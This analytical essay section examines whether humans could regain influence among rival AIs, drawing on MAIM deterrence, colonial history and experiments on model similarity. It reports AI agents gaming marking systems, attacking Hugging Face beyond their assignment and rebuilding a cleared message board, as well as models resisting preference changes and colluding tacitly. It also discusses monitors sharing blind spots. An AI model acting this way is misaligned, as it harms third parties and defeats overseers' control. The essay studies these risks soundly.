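Rival powers might be able to contain each other without forming a single government. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival building AI capable of overturning the balance of power would sabotage the project, starting with covert interference or cyberattacks and, if those failed, possibly bombing data centres. This threat is meant to deter both sides from trying to race ahead, and so to lower *u* in the model above.

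Although its name recalls mutual assured destruction, MAIM would disable a dangerous project before its completion, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Wildeford is sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and he and the researcher Oscar Delaney have objected that retaliation would be unreliable and that states might not know who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM requires neither reliable retaliation nor identification of the attacker, because a state can fear losing its project without knowing who would sabotage it.

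The objections about detection and delay are harder to answer. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. One is that a state must be able to see when its rival has crossed a forbidden line. The clearest line in MAIM is fully automated AI research, but a company could approach it in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Inspections would help, but a state might first need to threaten sabotage to get them, and it could not target that threat well without knowing what its rival was doing.

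MIRI also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. If someone corrupts a model, its developers can restore a saved version. Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games described in the essay, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept advancing. If delay were not enough to deter a state that hoped for world dominance, its rival might have to threaten wider attacks, which would make war more likely.

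Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. They also argue that large data centres are hard to hide or move underground because they give off so much heat, and that automated research would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, leaving time to act. They intend MAIM to hold only for some years, while states develop ways to verify agreements.

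That limit matters if the danger is supposed to stay low for centuries. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence would slow AI progress but probably not stop it permanently. If projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. A state that protected its AI from theft would therefore also weaken deterrence.

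Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates how likely MAIM is to work, assuming China tries to stop an American project. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay the project by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Together, these give MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of working. Even then, he thinks it would last for years or decades only if each side could verify what the other was doing.

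Delaney also gives a reason to think *u* might be low without MAIM. A superintelligence might struggle to disable every nuclear weapon, since a country can keep its command systems off outside networks. If dozens of warheads survived an attack, the leader would still face retaliation. This would protect whoever controlled the weapons, which after a takeover might be the AIs.

Most of this debate is about governments that still control their AIs, so it is mainly relevant to preventing a loss of influence. AIs that had already taken over could threaten each other's data centres and successors in the same way. They might detect violations more reliably than people can, but their computers might be better protected and they might have less time to settle a crisis.

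Suppose their threats halved *u* to 1 per cent a year but doubled *h* to 1 per cent. People's chance of recovery would rise from 29 to 33 per cent, but their chance of dying in a catastrophe would rise from 14 to 33 per cent. The standoff might also make the AIs secure enough to need human allies less. If that halved *r*, the chance of recovery would fall to 20 per cent.

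## History: weak peoples and states between rival powers

Many weak peoples have lived between powerful rivals, and their history is a rough test of the idea that rivalry gives the weak more freedom to act than a single ruler does. Most were trying to keep their influence, so their experience is weaker evidence about how to regain it.

Adelman and Aron, in *From Borderlands to Borders*, define "borderlands" as zones that rival colonial powers contested. They argue that these zones decisively shaped relations between peoples on North America's frontiers, and that the colonisers' original purposes alone cannot explain how those relations differed. The Haudenosaunee are a good test of this argument because they dealt first with two empires and then with one.

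### The Haudenosaunee between France and Britain

The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, were a confederacy of five nations, later six, in what is now upstate New York. French Canada lay to the north and the English colony of New York to the east. Both powers wanted Haudenosaunee furs, fighters and trade routes, and both claimed the land. *Iroquoia* (2025), a history of the confederacy, describes how a French governor marched on the Haudenosaunee in 1684. Otreouti, an Onondaga leader, told him that they depended on neither colony and would trade wherever they liked. The governor's army was too sick and hungry to fight and turned back.

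Having two powerful neighbours did not keep the Haudenosaunee safe. Between 1687 and 1696, French-led armies destroyed villages and food stores in every nation except the Cayuga. A peace in 1701 ended these wars. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Great Peace of Montreal, 1701*, the Haudenosaunee could trade freely and buy French goods more cheaply. In return, they promised to stay neutral in any war between England and France and to accept a French settlement at Detroit. The encyclopedia stresses France's gains, including freedom to expand militarily for half a century. *Iroquoia* stresses the four decades of relative peace that followed, in which the Haudenosaunee rebuilt their villages and attracted traders from both empires.

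War between the empires raised the price of Haudenosaunee help. In two months of 1747, the British agent William Johnson paid one Mohawk war leader £500 for prisoners and scalps. By comparison, New York allotted £170 in presents for all six nations in 1755. That year Johnson and the governor of Massachusetts, William Shirley, were both recruiting Haudenosaunee fighters for separate campaigns against the French, and Shirley offered up to 10 shillings a day. The fighters could therefore profit from competition between British recruiters as well as between Britain and France.

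Neutrality worked best for those who lived far from the British. The Seneca had about 1,000 fighting men and mostly kept them at home. Johnson still built a fort for one of their villages and sent it corn, and in 1757 his commander told him to send a smith and trade goods in the hope of winning the Seneca back. The Mohawks, who had British settlers all around them, did more of the fighting. After the Battle of Lake George in 1755, Mohawk survivors complained that the British had promised to use them only as scouts but then put them at the front, where several of their leaders died.

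The war also damaged the Haudenosaunee food supply. Armies trampled cornfields, settlers cleared the woods where deer lived, and the British dammed rivers and banned fish traps that blocked their boats. Together with epidemics and early frosts, this left many families hungry, and they turned to Johnson for food. By 1758 he was using that need to recruit soldiers. When Oneida and Tuscarora families asked for help after frost killed their crops, he gave them a little and said more would depend on their deserving it. The Haudenosaunee bargaining position was already weakening while France was still in the war.

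Britain captured Fort Niagara and Québec in 1759 and Montréal in 1760. According to *Iroquoia*, Haudenosaunee men could then no longer get money and food by offering military service, and the British commander wanted to restrict their supply of guns and ammunition. In 1763 France gave up its claims in Canada and the Great Lakes region. Britain forbade its colonists to settle west of the Appalachian Mountains but did not send enough troops to enforce the ban.

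The Haudenosaunee clearly had more freedom to act between two empires than under one. But the colonial population of New York was also growing, from about 20,000 in 1700 to 65,000 in 1740 and 160,000 in 1770, so settlers would probably have taken more Haudenosaunee land even if Britain had not defeated France.

The American Revolution soon put the Haudenosaunee between two rival powers again, and this time it did them far more harm than good. Most Mohawks sided with Britain, while many Oneida and Tuscarora sided with the Americans. In 1779, George Washington ordered his generals to destroy Haudenosaunee settlements and crops, and they burned dozens of communities just before a harsh winter. Survivors returned and rebuilt, and *Iroquoia* argues that their dispossession was never inevitable.

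### Poland and its three neighbours

In the eighteenth century, the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth was a large, weak state between Russia, Prussia and Austria. It lost its territory partly because these three were rivals. Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria seemed ready to fight to limit Russia's gains. Frederick the Great of Prussia arranged for all three to take Polish land instead, which they did in 1772, avoiding a war among themselves. As in the voting game described earlier, the weak party had no leverage because the strong ones could reach a deal without it.

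Poland then signed a defensive alliance with Prussia in 1790, but Prussia refused to help when Russia invaded two years later. In 1793 Russia and Prussia each took more land and forced the Polish parliament to approve it. After a Polish uprising in 1794, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what was left in 1795.

France, a fourth power, gave the Poles a partial and temporary recovery. Napoleon created the Duchy of Warsaw in 1807 from land that Prussia had taken, and enlarged it in 1809 after defeating Austria. The duchy did not survive his defeat. In 1815 the victors set up a Polish kingdom with the Russian tsar as its king. Russia abolished its autonomy after an uprising in 1830–31, and absorbed it completely after another in 1863–64. During the second uprising, Prussia agreed to let Russian troops pursue rebels across its border. Both countries ruled Poles and so had reason to want the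 uprising to fail.

The First World War set Russia against the other two. Both sides wanted Polish support, and in 1916 Germany and Austria-Hungary proclaimed a Polish kingdom, partly to recruit soldiers, but kept control of it. Poland became independent only in November 1918, 123 years after the last partition, when all three empires had collapsed. It took an unusual combination of events for all three to collapse, because Russia had fought on the side that eventually won. In 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland again.

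Having three rulers probably didn't help the Poles more than having one would have. Finland and Estonia, which Russia had ruled alone, declared independence in 1917 and 1918, and they needed only one empire to collapse rather than the three that Poland needed. Rivalry still mattered in all these cases, because Russia collapsed during a war with other great powers. A ruler of the whole world would have no such enemies, which is why Caplan fears that a totalitarian world government could last.

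### Allies left out of the settlement

Native nations that fought for European powers often had no say in the peace. Many had sided with France before 1763 but took no part in the treaty in which France gave up its claims to the land they lived on. Twenty years later, in the treaty that ended the American Revolution, Britain gave up its claims south of the Great Lakes and did not mention the Native peoples who lived there, including its own allies.

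In 1784 Britain granted land in Canada to its Mohawk allies and others who had fled, but they did not recover their homes in New York. The Oneida had sided with the Americans, who won, but by 1788 they had ceded most of their land to the state of New York.

In India, outsiders gained power by exploiting rivalries between local leaders. In 1757 the English East India Company conspired with Mir Jafar, a military commander in Bengal, to overthrow the province's ruler. The company made Mir Jafar ruler, then removed him three years later. He had treated the company as a useful ally in a local dispute and ended up depending on it. People competing with one another could make the same mistake with an AI while they are still stronger than it.

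Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, uses colonial history to warn against relying on rivalry between AIs. European states constantly fought one another but still divided much of the world among themselves fairly peacefully. Kokotajlo imagines someone in a Native American nation giving advice like Hanson's, which would be to register as a nation, sign treaties, and trust the laws and balance of power Europeans use among themselves. He thinks this advice would have been disastrous, and he expects rival AIs to treat people the way European states treated the peoples they colonized.

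The warning fits many colonial cases, but rivals have sometimes left a weaker country independent. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British and French colonies. It had to give up territory to both powers, but in 1896 they agreed to respect the independence of its central region, which kept their colonies apart. Siam also had a working government that they could negotiate with. Its position between empires was not enough by itself to protect it, since Poland also lay between rival powers, which divided it among themselves.

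### Does the number of great powers affect war?

Political scientists have long debated whether wars are more common with one, two or several great powers. The answer matters for recovery because wars between AIs could give people opportunities but could also kill them.

The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* reviews the disagreement over how the number of great powers affects stability. Kenneth Waltz argued that a world with two great powers is more stable than a world with several, because two powers have fewer opportunities to fight or misjudge each other. On similar grounds, John Mearsheimer predicted in 1990 that Europe would return to conflict after the Cold War. The Stimson Center considers that prediction highly inaccurate, even though Russia later invaded Ukraine.

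Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued that arms races are less likely to end in war when there are several powers. Dale Copeland adds that a great power in such a world is warier of starting a war it might lose. Other scholars think a world with a single dominant power is the most peaceful because that power can suppress conflicts early, but Nuno Monteiro expects the dominant power to fight smaller opponents that refuse to submit. Joseph Grieco sees little reason to think that the number of great powers affects the chance of war.

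Statistical research has not settled the argument. Reviewing it, the Stimson Center concludes that wars are more frequent when there are several great powers, but the additional wars are mostly civil wars and small conflicts. Such findings rely on unreliable classifications. Three analyses of 1919, for example, disagree about whether the world had one dominant power, several about equally strong powers, or several unequal ones. Periods without several great powers have also been rare. The best-known one, the Cold War, was also the first with nuclear weapons, so researchers cannot easily tell whether those weapons or having only two great powers kept the superpowers from fighting each other.

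These studies mostly count wars and do not measure how much influence weak parties have. A world that is stable for the great powers can be deadly for everyone else. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but enormous numbers of people in Korea, Vietnam and Cambodia died during their rivalry. The most relevant finding for bargaining is Glenn Snyder's argument that countries have a much wider choice of allies when there are several great powers than when there are two. This fits the hope that people could play AIs against each other, although Poland's treaty with Prussia shows how little protection an alliance may give.

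### How far the comparison holds

All these peoples had something their stronger neighbours wanted. The Haudenosaunee had fighters, furs and detailed knowledge of the country. *Iroquoia* notes that even in 1779, the American general invading their land complained that his maps were confusing. The empires that divided Poland gained millions of taxpayers and potential soldiers. AIs with robots and satellites might not need human fighters or guides, and people who had already lost their land would have much less to offer than the Haudenosaunee did.

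The weak parties could also think as quickly and as well as the strong. Otreouti saw that the French governor, who claimed to have come in peace, had planned to attack. Canaghquiesa, an Oneida leader, reminded Johnson that Oneidas had repeatedly warned the British to protect Fort Oswego before the French destroyed it. Both men understood war and trade at least as well as the officials they dealt with. People bargaining with AIs would probably think more slowly and understand less than the AIs.

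The Poles had time to wait. They kept their language and religion through several generations of foreign rule, and the empires that ruled them had reason to keep them alive because they needed people to farm and fight. AIs might have no such need for people. If AIs controlled the food supply, they could pressure everyone as Johnson pressured hungry families. If they wanted the land for other purposes, people might not survive long enough for the AIs' alliances to break down.

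Rival AIs might also differ from rival states. Russia's empire fell when its soldiers mutinied and its cities ran short of food, but a group of AIs might not be vulnerable to either problem. Russia, Prussia and Austria cooperated against the Poles for decades, but they remained separate states that could later fight each other, which gave the Poles an opening. AIs that merged could not fight each other later, so people would never get the same opening.

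People today could have an advantage over the Haudenosaunee and the Poles, who had no part in designing the empires they faced, because people are building the AIs and can still prepare before they lose power.

Three well-known cases also cannot show how often weak peoples recover. Peoples who died out quickly left fewer records of their bargaining than the Haudenosaunee did, so historians know more about those who lasted. In these cases, only the Poles lost their state completely and then regained it, and one recovery in 123 years is far too little evidence to estimate the yearly chance of recovery for people living under AIs.

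## Experiments: whether today's AI models check or side with one another

Researchers can put the same question to a hundred AI models and compare the answers, which historians cannot do with past events such as the partitions of Poland. Most of these experiments use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The results matter for recovery because several of the hopes described earlier depend on AIs differing from one another. For example, an AI can expose a rival's plot only if it notices what the rival has hidden, and switching to another AI helps people only if it might give a different answer.

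### Shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are right, so Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often the models in a pair agreed on questions they both got wrong. In their first dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. Two models that picked wrong options at random would agree a third of the time, but the real pairs agreed about 60 per cent of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the real pairs agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent for random picks.

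Models shared more of their mistakes when they came from the same company. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in more than 99 per cent of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

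Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models are more alike in their mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by ability and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. They used a different measure of similarity, which corrects for accuracy and accounts for how confident each model is.

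Nine models also acted as judges, marking other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a larger Llama model 67 per cent of the time, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test, by 51 per cent to 41.

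A judge can behave like this without any loyalty to the model it is marking. If both make the same mistake, the judge will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge cannot recognise a right answer to a question it would get wrong. This is a problem for anyone who plans to use an older, trusted AI to monitor a newer, more capable one.

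Suppose three AIs each miss a tenth of their rivals' plots. If their blind spots are unrelated, only one plot in a thousand will get past all three, but if their blind spots are identical, one in ten will. People may not be able to tell which is the case, because AIs that have all missed a plot will all report that nothing is wrong. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* therefore suggests treating unanimous agreement about an unfamiliar or ambiguous case as a possible warning sign.

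Kim and colleagues simulated hiring, which resembles people's search for a patron among AIs. Up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews if the rankings were unrelated. In the simulation, about 20 per cent got none. By this measure, the 20 firms gave applicants about as many chances as five or six firms with unrelated rankings would have.

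Some of this overlap is reasonable, since some applicants were a bad fit for the job. But someone every AI turns away has no patron, even if the AIs had good reasons.

### Are the models alike, or are some questions hard?

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the models in the studies by Kim and Goel and their colleagues may agree because they tend to get the same easy questions right and the same hard ones wrong. When the researchers allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the unexplained agreement between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

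However, Jo and colleagues could tell which questions were hard only by seeing which ones the models got wrong. If every model has the same blind spot, a question that falls into it will look hard. They demonstrated this by analysing OpenAI's models alone, which probably have a good deal in common. They found no unexplained agreement between these models until they added other companies' models for comparison. They conclude that they cannot tell whether the models are independent or so alike that the method fails to detect it. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of what the questions have in common could explain away any pattern of agreement.

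Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty, but they found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions and concluded that difficulty did not explain much of the trend. The disagreement is unresolved, but it matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the danger. If a plot is hard for any AI to detect, several AIs will all miss it even if they have nothing else in common. Building more varied AIs would help with shared blind spots but not with plots of that kind.

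Forecasts of real events have similar difficulties. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who both give heads a 50 per cent chance will make the same error however the coin lands. But all three models also overestimated the chance that the answer to a question would be yes.

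Counting companies is therefore a poor way to count independent AIs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how similarly the models behave and then checking whether this similarity predicts when they fail together.

Shared weaknesses could also help people. Gradient Institute warns that a single hostile prompt or unusual situation might make every AI in a group fail at once. People who had lost their influence to such a group could use one weakness against all the AIs, instead of having to find a separate one for each. A dozen AIs that were alike in this way would be about as exposed as a singleton of the same design. But the AIs would probably be looking for the weakness too, and they might repair it first.

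### Thinking of the same thing

Models also give similar responses when there is no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and examined 25 of the models in detail. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 71 to 82 per cent, as measured by software that scores how close two texts are in meaning. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

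In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this evidence is weaker than it looks. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, and such pairs naturally score very low for similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20 and 32 per cent of those pairs scored above 0.8, the level that was supposed to indicate convergence. Pairs in the original data passed that level two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried. They leave open whether the hivemind is real, partly because nobody had collected people's answers to the same requests.

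*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) uses a simpler test that avoids the argument about similarity scores. Parikh asked 105 models, including releases from 2026, to name one thing in each of 95 categories, and also to pick any word in English. Most models answered each request eight times. When asked for a tree, they said "oak" 95 per cent of the time. When asked for any word, they said "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories where Parikh could compare them.

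The models were not just choosing common words. The favourite answer took 63 per cent of the answers, but it would have taken about 12 per cent on average if the models had picked among the answers in proportion to how often each word appears in ordinary text. In three families of models whose developers had published intermediate versions, the largest step towards the usual answers came during training on examples of good replies. Models with little training of this kind gave more unusual answers.

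These results are relevant to whether AIs could conspire without communicating. If two models had to meet at a tree without discussing which kind, they would both choose an oak about 90 per cent of the time. AIs that wanted to act together could use such obvious choices to settle on a time, a place or a fair division. But making the same choice doesn't give them a reason to act together, and people could predict the choice of an oak as easily as the models could.

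This sameness can also change. Newer models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Qwen have tended to give more conventional answers than older ones, but Anthropic's latest generation has become less conventional. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the wording of a request reliably made the answers more varied. Developers and users could therefore make AIs less predictable while they still decide how the AIs are trained and used.

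### Do the models want the same things?

Rival models can make the same mistakes and still have different preferences, so their preferences need separate study. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing on a list of 500 that ranged from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They used these choices to calculate how each model ranked the outcomes. More capable models had rankings that were more consistent and more like one another's. The researchers suspect the rankings were similar because the models learned from much the same text.

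Worryingly, GPT-4o appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and more capable models were less willing to have their preferences changed. Most of them, however, disliked outcomes that gave an AI power through physical force.

Similar rankings weaken the hope that one of many AIs would turn out to be a protector, but they would not necessarily make AIs allies. Two AIs may both rank "You receive a pet parrot" first, but if there is only one parrot, they are rivals for it. Two equally selfish AIs with identical rankings could fight over power and computing for the same reason.

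The models' values also differ. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes more than 300,000 scenarios in which 12 leading models had to put one value ahead of another. Models from different families differed systematically in the values they favoured. This is compatible with the convergence Mazeika and colleagues found, since people who agree that honesty and kindness are both good can still disagree about which matters more. Such differences might be enough for someone looking for a patron, because an AI that gives slightly more weight to fairness than its rivals do could be the one that lets people speak in a dispute.

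It is less clear that these preferences affect what models do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) inferred seven models' preferences from their choices between pairs of outcomes. The resulting rankings correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for checking. They then had the models write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that if a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving lives in a certain country. The model had ranked some of these outcomes highly and others near the bottom.

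Other AI models then compared the entries without knowing what had been on offer. Excluding ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since entries written after an instruction to make a strong effort won about 77 per cent of the time. They did worse when winning would have paid for something harmful, and those entries won only about 40 per cent of the time against entries with no sponsor.

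These models worked no harder for outcomes they claimed to prefer. A bargain requires a partner that will change its behaviour to get what it wants, so this finding equally weakens the hope that people could bargain for an AI's support and the fear that rival AIs will bargain for one another's.

The experiment may also have missed real motives, because a model had little reason to believe the sponsor existed. The poorer work for harmful causes is a more useful result, because it hints that an AI might serve a cruel owner badly. But the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the result may reflect that training rather than concern for the victims.

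### A taste for AI writing

An AI might side with other AIs against people even without planning to. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito et al., 2024; final version 2025) tests one way this could happen. It uses 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with one description by a person and others by AI models. Five models chose between the human description and an AI description of the same item. Human judges made some of the same choices.

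The models preferred AI writing much more strongly than the human judges did. Depending on the model, they chose GPT-4's product description over the human-written one 77 to 95 per cent of the time, while the human judges chose it only 36 per cent of the time. Laurito and colleagues warn that AIs making economic decisions could discriminate against people in general.

The models did not especially favour their own work. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of these choices. Models chose their own descriptions about 2 percentage points more often than expected, given how much all the models liked those descriptions and how much each model liked AI writing in general. That difference could easily be chance, and the analysis would almost certainly have detected a real difference of 5 points. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models from the same company,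 did not especially favour each other's work either.

An earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues seems to contradict this. Four models answered questions using one passage from a search and one written by an AI, and they relied more on passages they had written themselves. But Żatuchin points out that a model's own passage repeats what the model already believes, so the models may have preferred these passages because they agreed with them, not because they had written them.

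In the cases Żatuchin could check, the typical model also made about 40 per cent of its decisions purely by whether a description came first or second. One model picked the first description 92 per cent of the time when judging a certain rival's work. Showing each pair in both orders prevents this bias from creating a false preference for AI writing, but deliberate solidarity between these models is hard to believe when their choices depend so much on something this trivial.

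An appeal to an AI ruler might therefore do worse if a person wrote it than if another AI did. People could ask an AI to write it, and since the models favor such similar writing, one version might work on all of them. But people would then rely on an AI to make their case to anyone they wanted to persuade, and an AI acting for its own ends could change what they were asking for.

In these experiments, though, the two descriptions were always of the same product, paper or film. An AI that prefers a rival's prose might still judge a dispute between that rival and a person fairly, but the experiments included no such disputes.

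### Acting together without an agreement

AIs can act against people's interests without liking each other. Jo and colleagues mention the concern that firms using similar pricing software could keep prices high without intending to. Suppose two AIs sell food to 100 people. The food costs each AI $6 to supply, and both charge $10, so each sells to 50 people and makes $200 a day. If one cuts its price to $9, it gets all 100 customers and makes $300 that day. Its rival then matches the cut, and from then on each makes only $150 a day. After two days of matched prices, the AI that cut first has lost the extra $100 it made, and it falls further behind each day after that. Neither AI has any reason to cut its price, and they can both keep it at $10 without ever exchanging a message.

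The same reasoning applies if people offer their support to the highest bidder among the AIs. Each AI could keep its offer low because it expects the others to match any increase. Similar AIs would find this easier, since each could predict the others' response by considering what it would do itself. The reasoning fails if one AI needs people's help urgently, for instance to survive an attack, because it will care more about getting that help than about what it gives up later. People's best opportunities would then come during crises, when they would also be in the most danger.

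Similarity between AIs could partly replace the need to read each other's code. Suppose an AI in Salib and Goldstein's game believes that, whichever option it picks, the other will pick the same one with probability *q*. Holding back is then worth 3,000*q* points on average, and attacking is worth 1,000*q* + 5,000(1 − *q*). Holding back is better if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

Many decision theorists would reject this calculation, because one AI's choice does not cause the other's. The experiments also don't provide a value for *q*. The 60 per cent agreement that Kim and colleagues found was between wrong answers to exam questions, where neither model gained anything by differing. Two models that both say "oak" might choose differently if one of them could get 5,000 points by doing so.

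### Rivals with nothing to lose

Researchers also have language models play rivals, such as competing sellers in a simulated market or leaders of hostile countries in a simulated crisis. These games can show that a model understands threats and deception, or that it tends to escalate when the rules reward it. They are weaker evidence of how an AI with power of its own would behave, because the model pursues the aim its prompt gives it, faces no consequences if it loses, and may play a wartime leader the way such leaders behave in the books it was trained on.

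Zhou and Ackerman's results make this problem worse. If a model will not write a better essay for an outcome it claims to prefer, its willingness to fire a missile in a game is weak evidence of what it would risk a real war for. These games' results are most relevant to governments that might let such models advise them or give orders, because those models would also be following a prompt, but the weapons would be real.

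Another difference is that the bargains and betrayals that matter for recovery would develop over years, while a model in most of these experiments answers a single request and keeps no memory of it. Most of the experiments on similarity and favouritism also lack the repeated dealings and free communication that Drexler thinks favour collusion. AIs with more freedom may behave differently. Gradient Institute notes that in 2026, agents in training and testing at leading AI companies, each meant to work alone, found one another and began working together without being explicitly told to.

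## Incidents of 2026: stopping and bargaining with many AI systems

A researcher can end an experiment by closing a program, but stopping many AIs at work across the world might require everyone who runs one to act. Bargaining with the AIs would require finding someone able to make promises on their behalf. Events in 2026, when people still owned all the machines, gave some evidence about both problems.

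Suppose ten companies and governments each run a powerful AI, and the danger passes only if all ten shut theirs down. If each independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. To raise that to 90 per cent, each would have to be about 99 per cent likely to agree. A lasting stop is even less likely if the parties must decide afresh every year, because at 90 per cent each, the chance that all ten agree five years running is about 0.5 per cent.

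These figures are too pessimistic if the parties respond to the same events. After a disaster, ten frightened governments might all agree for the same reason, and the chance of unanimity would then be close to 90 per cent. Unanimity may also be unnecessary. If eight of the ten are enough, because they can coerce or outbuild the other two, the chance of getting at least eight is about 93 per cent. People need all ten only if one remaining AI could do the harm by itself, or if one holdout would lead the others to give up.

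### A single switch

A single switch that could stop every AI would remove the need for ten consents, but anyone who captured it would control all the AIs. Suppose that each switch has a 10 per cent chance of falling into the hands of a hostile AI or a would-be dictator. People would then have a 90 per cent chance of keeping a single switch. With ten independent switches, they would have only a 35 per cent chance of keeping all ten, but the chance of losing all ten would be one in ten billion. A single switch is therefore better if people must be able to stop every AI, but not if they mainly need to keep some AIs out of a usurper's hands. A flaw common to all ten switches would remove most of the protection against losing them all.

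Bargaining after a takeover involves a similar trade-off. If each of ten AI rulers had an independent 10 per cent chance of being willing to give people a share in decisions, the chance that at least one was willing would be 65 per cent, the same as the chance of finding a protector. One would be enough if it could act alone in its own territory. If every AI had a veto, the chance would fall to one in ten billion, compared with 10 per cent under a single ruler. Having many rulers therefore helps people who want a refuge or a local government, but makes it harder to win a say in matters that affect the whole planet, such as what the AIs do to the atmosphere. A single ruler could settle everything at once, but nobody could force it to honour the agreement.

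### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. An agent here is a running copy of a model that works through a task on a computer. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability with some of its usual safeguards switched off. It had intended them to work alone and without internet access.

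In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered one another on an improvised message board, where they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in.

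Most of these agents had impossible tasks and were trying to find out how the test was marked so they could pass anyway. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but joined because it might help the group's research into cheating, and because they generally tended to help their peers.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The incident is strong evidence that copies can cooperate on a large scale without being told to. Goedecke's doubt that copies would act as a guild now looks weaker, since these agents had separate tasks and still worked for one another. The incident also counts against relying too heavily on Drexler's advice to let AIs communicate only through narrow channels. OpenAI cleared an earlier message board when it took the affected system offline on July 5, but agents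 had a new one running on July 8, the day after OpenAI resumed the tests.

The evidence is much weaker for rival AIs. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributes most of the activity to one internal OpenAI model and only about 5 per cent to another, GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also had little to compete for. If one found a way to fool the marking system, the others could use it too, whereas two AIs that want the same territory cannot both have it.

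Some agents did make sacrifices for the group by running experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts at the test. But recruiters looked for agents that had little to lose by helping, because they had nearly used up their budget or believed they had already disqualified themselves. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were a small minority, although many of the others may never have come across it.

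The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT. The company made this measurement itself, after the event.

### Who noticed, and who could stop it

Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13, a week before OpenAI linked the attack to its own test. A victim with good enough defences can therefore stop an attack without the consent of whoever runs the AIs. This protects only the victim, and the agents then gained further access to OpenAI's systems.

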